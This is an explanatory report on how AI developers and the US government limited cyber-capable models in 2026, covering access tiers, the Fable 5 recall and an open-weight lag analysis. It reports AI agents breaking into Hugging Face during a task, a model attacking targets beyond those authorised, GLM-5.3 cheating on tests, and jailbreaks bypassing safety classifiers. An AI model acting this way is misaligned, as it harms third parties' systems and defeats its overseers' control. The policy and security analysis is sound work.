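OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical security abilities in Astra, and confirmed the rating on 1 September. Its framework requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release.

OpenAI based the rating on benchmarks and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model had learned about the vulnerabilities in the test during training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 more recent vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also found and exploited two previously unreported vulnerabilities. In the expert assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

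The safeguards had to address the risk that an attacker would use Astra to exploit unknown flaws in critical systems or carry out a whole attack, and the risk that Astra would do damage without anyone asking it to. OpenAI had a recent example of the second risk from July, when agents in its test environment broke into the AI company Hugging Face while working on a task.

After that incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra until it had secured their environments, and restarted the main one on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the possible Critical rating also led OpenAI to pause internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Because both the incident and the possible rating caused delays,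 it's hard to tell how much the rating alone would have changed.

For the release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably. In tests that used jailbreaks to request forbidden security help, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also monitors the model's reasoning and actions, and can pause a task if the model seems to be exceeding its authority. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops. These checks can interrupt programmers whose work has nothing to do with security.

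OpenAI reserved Astra's most advanced security functions, including large-scale vulnerability searches and exploit chains, for vetted defenders. A small group of testers got access first, and Daybreak Blue members were to follow. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reported that, as of November, OpenAI was still extending early access in that tier to more organisations and individual researchers. Many defenders had to wait at least two months for functions OpenAI thought they should have.

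The rating had some effect, since OpenAI delayed a product it wanted to sell. But OpenAI itself assigned the rating, designed the safeguards and decided they were good enough. It made that decision only 25 days after its first warning.

### Relaxed filters or a separate model

Anthropic gives vetted users the same models as everyone else, with the classifiers relaxed, so defenders don't have to wait for a special version.

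This works only if the classifiers do most of the blocking. They seem to on Anthropic's models, since turning them on removed most of Opus 4.7's CyberGym score. They blocked much less on GPT-5.6 Sol, and removing them made almost no difference in OpenAI's test of advanced security work. Daybreak Blue removed Sol's security filters, but eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that the model could still refuse some highly dual-use requests.

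Verification helped far more in Kassianik and colleagues' hacking exercises, so a general model with fewer filters may be enough for practice and routine testing. OpenAI had to change the model itself to support advanced exploitation.

With a separate model, the developer can also train new behaviour. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets that a researcher has authorised. In a test that surrounded a difficult task with easily compromised services, the model went beyond the authorised targets in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Riley reports that GPT-6 Cyber never did so when given added safety instructions. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test, and it may be less clear on a real network which targets are authorised.

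It's less certain that the separate model is a better hacker. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most security tasks, and the model found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. The security company Irregular found the two models broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks. Anthropic lists a higher CyScenarioBench score for Mythos 5.2 (76.3%) than for GPT-6 Cyber (61%), but the two developers' scores come from different sets of tasks, so they don't show which approach is better.

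OpenAI has to train and test each Cyber model separately, and it released GPT-6 Cyber about two months after Astra. A model trained to refuse less also offers less protection if the checks around it fail. Astra may offer a compromise. It refuses nearly all exploit requests under standard access but completes most of them for vetted defenders. OpenAI apparently got most of the benefit of a permissive model without training a separate one, although its published figures don't show how much of the difference came from the filters and how much from the model.

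### Companies choosing the defenders

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new source of power over the security industry. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. A security firm with the best model may find flaws that its competitors miss, so the AI companies' decisions can affect which firms succeed. Google now makes similar choices, and in September it gave Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first.

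OpenAI says it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It proposes to use objective criteria and, over time, automated checks, so that its staff don't have to choose who gets access. Its cybersecurity action plan also argued against both releasing these abilities without restriction and limiting them to a few organisations.

This is a good answer for the lower tiers, where thousands of people can pass the same identity check, but a much weaker one for the most powerful models. OpenAI chose a small group to test Astra's advanced security functions, and GPT-6 Cyber went first to a select group of approved Daybreak Red customers. Even when checks are automated, the company has to write the criteria.

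Anthropic publishes detailed criteria, but it can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be the best home for large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also hear appeals, and it would have no products to sell. It would still have to reject some applicants, because attackers could also use a model that was available to every defender.

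The companies can also influence who learns about a flaw. In May, Anthropic changed its disclosure policy for Glasswing after lawmakers and others argued that limits on sharing findings could disadvantage smaller organisations. Representative Josh Gottheimer had written to Anthropic's chief executive that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks (Quartz, 2026). This was a sensible objection, since when a partner finds a flaw in shared software, others may need to fix it too.

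### Small teams, volunteers and other countries

Large organisations had a clear advantage at the start, and they still do in the higher tiers. Anthropic doesn't accept individuals for Red Team Access, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work. A freelance tester can apply for Defense Access but must build exploits without Anthropic's help.

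The lower tier is much easier to enter. An open-source maintainer can apply with a photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. In early October, its target for all applications was seven business days. Red Team reviews now take longer than their two-week target because of high demand, but applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait.

Anthropic requires a paid plan, which may deter volunteers. It also offers open-source projects regular free scans through OSS Scanner, which it says can propose patches as well as find flaws. This may help a volunteer more than direct access to a model, but the volunteer still needs time to check the results.

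Small companies can also hire a security firm that has access. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes partners that use its models to test customers' systems and fix what they find. The customers don't need to pass OpenAI's checks, but they have to pay the partner and trust it with their systems. This also gives the chosen firms more business, which is part of the "kingmakers" objection.

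Defenders outside the United States can also get access. Glasswing reached organisations in more than fifteen countries, Anthropic accepts passports and national identity cards as identification, and its list of accreditations for testing firms includes a British government scheme. But the US government helps review every application for the top tier, so an electricity company in another country that needs that access depends on a government other than its own.

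Anthropic also considers the legal environment where an applicant is based and the risk that somebody could compel the organisation to hand over its access. It is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but they mean that an honest hospital or researcher could be refused access because of their government's behaviour. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, in the US and abroad.

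Neither company's programme rules include approval rates, by country or organisation size. Without them, it's hard to know how many legitimate applicants fail the checks, or how many never apply because they expect to fail.

### Stolen accounts and dishonest members

A criminal who steals a vetted account gets the model that the developer tried to withhold. If, hypothetically, OpenAI verified 5,000 people and thieves took over one account in a thousand each year, they would gain about five verified accounts a year. Admitting more people would make access fairer, but it would also increase the number of stolen accounts.

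Tiers reduce the damage because most members can't get the most dangerous help. Anthropic also caps the number of users in the higher tiers. If an organisation exceeds its limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces there lose access until it is back within the limit. Access is less restricted on the Team plan, where Defense Access applies to everyone in the organisation, including people who do no security work.

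Both companies have tightened login rules. Anthropic requires phishing-resistant authentication, which a fake login page can't capture, for the two higher tiers. Defense Access will require it from 15 December. Until then, its members can still use API keys, the codes that let software call a model, as long as the keys expire within seven days. An attacker who stole a new key could do a lot in that time. OpenAI goes further with GPT-6 Cyber by requiring API requests to come from approved networks by default, so a stolen key shouldn't work elsewhere.

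These measures don't stop a member who is dishonest from the start. The spies Anthropic caught in 2025 pretended to work for real security firms. A state could instead register a company, wait a year and hire two certified testers. Anthropic requires Red Team members to do background checks on their staff, but the members themselves attest that they have done them.

The developers therefore have to catch such members by monitoring their activity. OpenAI warns that it may limit access for customers whose activity it can't see, especially those using its models through another company's platform. Anthropic plans to use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to monitor members who keep their own records. Neither company's programme rules include a count of vetted accounts caught misusing a model, so outsiders can't tell whether abuse is rare or the monitoring misses it.

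## Why was Fable 5 withdrawn in June 2026, and what changed?

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote most of their security limits themselves, but in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic brought it back with a stricter filter that interrupts ordinary programming more often.

### From release to recall

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June, and gave Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI and private testers had helped test Fable's safeguards beforehand. Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* quotes a person close to the company as saying that the government had approved the release.

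In their own tests, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and resells its models, got Fable 5 to identify software flaws that Anthropic did not want it to identify. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with the White House on Thursday. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that Amazon was responding to a request for feedback and that officials had the National Security Agency (NSA) review Amazon's findings.

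Anthropic and the White House describe Friday differently. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an Anthropic source says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. A senior White House official quoted by IAPP called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

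At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic's engineers then spent more than two weeks negotiating with officials in Washington. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

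### How dangerous was the bypass?

Anthropic's main argument was that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, since weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate a flaw, but Anthropic says all eight other models it tried could do this too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. Anthropic called the work routine defensive security work and said the flaws were minor and already known.

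Fortune (2026) reports that officials heard this argument on the Friday and still maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the bypass unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5.

That stronger claim doesn't fit what outsiders have said about Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read it and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask. Anthropic had given her the report and brought in an outside expert to help assess it, so her review wasn't fully independent. But no official has published evidence that the technique did more than Anthropic and Moussouris describe.

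The government's case doesn't have to depend on those particular flaws, because a filter that fails on a harmless request may also fail on a dangerous one. Comparing Fable 5 with weaker models can't rule that out. An administration official told Axios that other models didn't pass the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, a partial bypass of Fable 5 matters more than the same bypass of GPT-5.5 because Fable 5 can be used to do more damage.

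Anthropic responds that the bypass worked only on requests within its safety margin. It also says that thousands of hours of testing before launch produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking tasks. The testing is reasonable evidence that the filters were hard to defeat completely, but it can't rule out that someone would do so later.

Lutnick's letter gave a different reason for the controls. Reuters saw a copy, and Freifeld and Shepardson report that Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds that China might try to copy the model by training another on its answers. Anthropic was already trying to keep foreign adversaries off its service.

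In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it came from the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). If so, the remedy is puzzling, because a filter against one technique does little to stop a foreign intelligence service from using Fable 5 for anything else. Lutnick wrote on 26 June that the department had considered the risk of diversion and found the safeguards appropriate, but his letter covered only Mythos 5 and a named list of users.

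Officials also complained about Anthropic's behavior. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak a minor risk and refused to fix it. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything and had received no details in the first call. These accounts come mostly from anonymous people on each side, and outsiders cannot determine which is right.

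The administration had been in dispute with Anthropic for months over military use of its models, so some commentators suspected a political motive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials weren't seriously frightened by Fable 5 and were using the law to hurt a company they disliked. The dispute may well have made the talks harder, but it doesn't explain why the government also pressed OpenAI to hold back its next model that month. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted.

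### The security leaders' letter

On Sunday 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted just over 40 signatories that evening, including Moussouris, the computer scientist Paul Vixie and the chief executive of the security firm Sophos. SC Media reported more than 100, and by Tuesday there were nearly 150.

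The signatories argued that the problem Amazon had found also existed in other leading models. They said the ban hurt defenders more than attackers, because attackers could keep using other tools, including Chinese models, while American defenders lost one of their best. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research" (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

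Moussouris also said that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Two weeks later, Anthropic described its new classifier and admitted that it would block more harmless work.

The letter is good evidence of what experienced defenders thought, but weaker evidence about the bypass. Few signatories had probably read Amazon's report, though Stamos had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute. Many also work for companies that sell or use AI security tools, so they had a commercial interest in getting the model back.

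It is also hard to say how much the ban harmed defenders. Fable 5 had been on sale for only a few days, its filters already blocked a lot of security work, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. The partners who had just received Mythos 5 probably lost the most. The signatories' worry about precedent doesn't depend on how much harm the ban did, because a company that has seen a rival lose its best product may decide to block defensive work in advance.

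### What the new classifier cost programmers

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report so that Fable 5 could go back on sale. The company says the classifier stops that technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the remaining cases may reveal some information but not enough detail to help an attacker.

Anthropic also admitted that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. This is the clearest public case of a developer tightening one safeguard in a way that hinders ordinary programmers, because Anthropic made a single change to a model already on sale and stated both its reason and who would be affected. Most changes to these filters come with a new model or policy, which makes their effects hard to isolate.

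But Anthropic didn't say how many additional harmless requests the classifier would block, so readers can't weigh the 99% against that drawback. The figure also applies to only one technique, and a filter that blocks it that well could still do badly against others.

Based on Anthropic's tests, the new classifier seems to add little protection. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration in those tests. Unless Opus 4.8's own filters also block the request, an attacker gets much the same help. A programmer whom the classifier blocks by mistake has to continue with a weaker model.

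The classifier may have done more good than this if it also catches attempts to find flaws too hard for Opus 4.8 to find. Anthropic hasn't published a test of whether it does. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) repeats the company's figures and gives no independent ones.

Government testers influenced how strict the filter became. A US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that Anthropic came to Washington wanting to show it had already solved the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, said the changes weren't good enough, and Anthropic made more. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

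Both statements could be true, since a tester can think well of a system and still want a known flaw fixed. But if CAISI did think the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong, it is harder to see why the government needed to take the model off the market while Anthropic fixed them.

Anthropic has since cut the number of security blocks, and in September it let everyone use Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities. It still blocks exploits, but the change seems to allow much of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. If so, programmers put up with extra interruptions for about two months because Anthropic was trying to prevent something it then decided to allow.

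### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Anthropic considered the jailbreak a narrow bypass with harmless results, while government officials considered it a threat to national security. They had no agreed standard for rating how serious a jailbreak was, so Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It published an early version, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), in July.

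The draft scores a jailbreak on four measures.

| Measure | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The output would greatly speed up an expert attacker |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works for many kinds of target or attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
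| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

Adding the four scores gives one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

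Reviewers may raise the resulting level but never lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique exposed a new and critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer could not fix the problem quickly, or if the jailbreak became worse when combined with others.

Anthropic proposes to use the levels to decide how fast it responds. For the worst cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid, it says it will start adding preliminary defences as soon as it confirms the severity. It also invited outside researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5 and said it was setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

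The draft sensibly separates skill at hacking from skill at prompting, so a jailbreak that any beginner can use doesn't score high for capability gain if it reveals only what beginners already know. The rule against lowering a score is also sensible, because it makes it harder for a developer to explain away an inconvenient result.

But the scale probably wouldn't have prevented the June dispute. By Anthropic's account, weaker models could do everything Amazon's technique had made Fable 5 do, so the jailbreak added no capability and would rate CJS-0. Officials thought the technique unlocked dangerous abilities, so they would have scored it much higher. The scale helps show where the two sides disagree, but they would still have needed a neutral tester to compare the models. Anthropic spent some of its two weeks on that comparison, but officials had wanted an answer in 90 minutes.

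The scale also rates a jailbreak by what it has done so far, but officials may have cared more about the implication that someone might soon find a worse one. It doesn't account for who is likely to use the technique, which was the concern in Lutnick's letter. The draft covers how urgently a developer should respond, but it sets no level at which a government should stop a company from selling a model.

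Another weakness is that Anthropic wrote the draft and published it just after losing its best model for almost three weeks. Under the draft's main rule, the jailbreak that caused the loss would hardly count. The rule is sound, but governments may be slow to accept a standard that a regulated company wrote, even though Anthropic called it an early draft and asked for criticism.

### The government's role since June

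Ten days before the controls, Trump had promised a voluntary system. His executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a framework for the strongest models. The NSA's director would use classified tests to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and to work with officials to pick those partners.

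Trump also wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorised mandatory licensing of new models. The Commerce Department then required a licence for Fable 5 under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 instead. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Others doubted that the power applied, because customers use an AI model remotely and the export regulations don't control remote access.

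Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the result "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts". Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law, with clear and fair rules. Kessler told Congress that other departments hadn't formally reviewed the June letter because such letters don't require it.

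CAISI's testing began before the dispute. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the centre had signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, and had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. After the recall, Anthropic promised to go further by giving officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, assigning staff to work beside government testers, reporting serious jailbreaks quickly, and providing computing power for government research.

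The agencies finished the voluntary framework in early August. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at a White House meeting agreed to it, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would see the details. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders didn't know about it, including which models it covers.

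Officials have good reasons to keep the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn what officials fear most. These reasons don't justify keeping the whole framework secret. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials could keep the tests classified and still publish a simple threshold, based on computing power or ability, so developers know whether the rules apply to them.

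The framework also may not be voluntary in practice. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". Kessler gave that reading some support in July by telling Congress that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's path. Companies that saw Fable 5 withdrawn within a day will probably cooperate, whatever the order says about licensing.

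The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), this puts the focus on how the administration will deal with Chinese models such as Kimi K3. An earlier Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, could give the kind of help at issue in June, since it was among the models that reproduced Fable 5's findings. The US government can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, even though it can make an American company tighten a filter.

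Officials have stayed involved since then. They help review applications for Anthropic's highest access tier, and Anthropic and OpenAI told them about the cryptographic weaknesses the companies disclosed on 5 December. Testing before release may spare customers another sudden recall. It could also hide the kind of trade-off Anthropic had to explain in June, because a developer that tightens its filters before launch to satisfy government testers doesn't have to tell programmers why their work keeps getting blocked.

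## Do the limits keep the ability from attackers?

On 1 December 2026, AISI published a test in which OpenAI's strongest models, with their security safeguards off, attacked a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised the network without human help in every run they completed.

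AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. Zero Energy follows many recommended security practices and has no weak path planted for the models to find, unlike AISI's earlier networks, such as the one that Mythos Preview first got through in April. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its networks before.

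| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. All twelve runs succeeded. The true success rate could be as low as about 74%, but even that is too high for luck to explain the result.

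The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model extra access. A real security team would have had a median of 15 hours to notice the intruder. The extra access may make the models look somewhat better than they would have from the starting position AISI intended.

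GPT-6 Astra has also attacked real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while Sol solved 14% to 17% at each level. Neither solved any "elite" challenges.

OpenAI blocks nearly all requests for exploits from ordinary customers, so the limits keep most of this ability from anyone who has no other way to get it.

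### What different attackers would gain

Many attackers have alternatives, so the limits should be judged by how much added ability they keep from attackers. Someone whom OpenAI refuses can still use ordinary hacking programs, an older model, a stolen account or a model downloaded from the internet. If one of these is enough for the attack, the refusal does little to hinder it.

A novice probably gains the most from a model that works alone, because the model supplies the skill. Filters also work best against novices, who are less likely to know how to get past them. But a novice can do plenty of harm without a model as strong as Astra, because weaker models can already break into poorly protected networks.

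Experienced criminals already have much of the skill and can buy the rest. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but that privately run agents could transform it by helping with many tasks at once. One criminal could manage teams of agents through the stages of several break-ins, as attackers had begun to do with Claude Code in 2025. For experienced criminals, AI mainly increases the number of victims they can attack. The limits on the strongest models matter most when the target is too well defended for a weaker model.

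A capable state has its own experts and can run its own models. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to help them work faster, more efficiently and at a larger scale. The unsolved elite challenges suggest that the best human teams can still do things that Astra can't. Filters on an American product therefore probably do more to keep such a state from gaining capacity than from gaining skill. The extra capacity is still useful, since a Chinese state-sponsored group chose to use Claude in 2025.

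AISI and Irregular tested models without people from any of these groups, so the differences between the groups are a matter of judgement. To measure them, researchers would have to give novices and experts the same targets, with and without the restricted model, and let both use whatever else they could find.

### Models that anyone can download

The main argument against the limits is that attackers can use an open-weight model instead. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can remove the model's safety training and run it without the developer's classifiers.

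In October, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated how long attackers have to wait for an open-weight model to match the best closed models. They used Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, an index of hacking ability, on which the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The best closed models had reached the same score six to seven months earlier.

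This estimate depends on one model's scores, which may overstate its ability. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests by Irregular in which GLM-5.3 broke its instructions, although it also succeeded at multistage attacks. Any such estimate also depends on its date, because the gap grows while closed models improve and shrinks when a new open model comes out.

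AISI has made its own estimates from security tests, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives one for general AI ability.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Security tests | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Security tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on a security index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on general ability | 93 days |

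Open models seem to be further behind in hacking than in general ability, though the last two rows cover different models. AISI warned that its July estimate used progress up to February, so the estimate couldn't show whether open models would match the later jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

An open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, now appears to match Claude Mythos 5. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the two on three new networks with stronger security. Mythos 5 came out in June, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi's weights about five months later, in November.

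Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. A week earlier, the hardest was Zero Energy, which both Astra models had solved with their safeguards off. This suggests that OpenAI's limits withhold an ability that attackers can't yet get by downloading an open model. If open models stay six or seven months behind, one should match GPT-6 Astra in about March or April 2027.

Open-weight developers have also tried to add limits. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company then delayed releasing the weights by two weeks in August to strengthen its controls, and gave selected security partners access first. Baptista and Chen report that it also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Critics replied that such measures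 are harder to enforce once people can download and alter the model.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but never past Claude's. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, and gains if open models look dangerous. But CAISI, a US government body, had reached a similar view of the previous model, GLM-5.2, in July. It found that the model's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits and that its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released in February.

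### What a delay of six months is worth

Limits on a closed model can delay attackers only until an open model catches up. The delay is shorter if attackers can steal vetted accounts or get past the filters.

In February, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks the best models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that continues, a model six to seven months ahead can complete tasks about 2.4 to 2.8 times as long (2^(6/4.7) to 2^(7/4.7)). Mythos Preview beat that trend, so the advantage may sometimes be larger.

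The delay protects people only if somebody uses it to fix flaws. Suppose defenders repair half of the remaining flaws every three months. After six months, attackers with a newly released open model would find a quarter of the original flaws still there. If defenders instead took a year to repair half, about 71% would still be there.

Anthropic tried to use such a delay with Project Glasswing, which gave defenders nearly five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights. The partners found a great many flaws in that time, though Anthropic has acknowledged that the project didn't reduce the risk enough.

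Software makers are fixing vulnerabilities faster. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, as saying that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand in October. But a hospital remains exposed until it installs the fixes, and these numbers don't measure how long that takes.

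Each fix also shows attackers where the flaw is. Open-source projects often publish a fix in their code before they ship the update that contains it, and attackers can exploit the flaw in the meantime. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits before the updates reached users. They succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker would still have had to get people to visit a malicious website.

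That experiment weakens the case for delaying attackers. If defenders use the time to find more flaws, they also publish more fixes, and anyone who installs them slowly may become easier to attack. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. An organisation that takes weeks to test an update can't patch that quickly, however long the developers delay attackers.

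Defenders may also be slower than attackers to use AI. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders can't yet use it as freely, and that attacks would probably grow as automated defences struggled to keep up (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A hospital can't let an agent rewrite its network settings unsupervised, whereas an attacker faces no consequences if an agent breaks something.

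### What attackers used in 2026

The NCSC's statements about attacks changed over the autumn. In September, after several months of record patching, Martin reported that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, experts still hadn't seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws suppliers were finding. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

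These statements are compatible, because attackers can use AI in more of their attacks before the total number of attacks rises much. In Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC blames the rise on frameworks that direct hacking agents. People originally built these frameworks for authorised testing, but attackers combine them with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. The agency added that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses.

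The rise began at about the time Z.ai released GLM-5.3, so attackers may have moved to open models because Anthropic and OpenAI had shut them out. But the frameworks were spreading at the same time, and the attackers might have chosen open models for their price or privacy anyway. The existence of resellers also shows that attackers still want closed models. A reseller hides the buyer's identity from the developer, but the classifiers still check each request unless the account has special access.

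Anthropic's investigators found no hacking with Fable or Mythos models up to August. That could mean the limits worked, attackers preferred other models, or Anthropic failed to detect the misuse. Public testing suggests that the safeguards on the leading closed models stop most attempts to bypass them, though perhaps not every determined attacker.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI can say how many apparent attackers they blocked and how many came back through other accounts. They can't see what a blocked attacker did elsewhere. Nobody keeps comparable records for open models, because the developer has no log of what a criminal does with a privately run copy. Investigators who find a break-in may never learn which model the attacker used. Developers' reports therefore probably understate how much attackers rely on open models.

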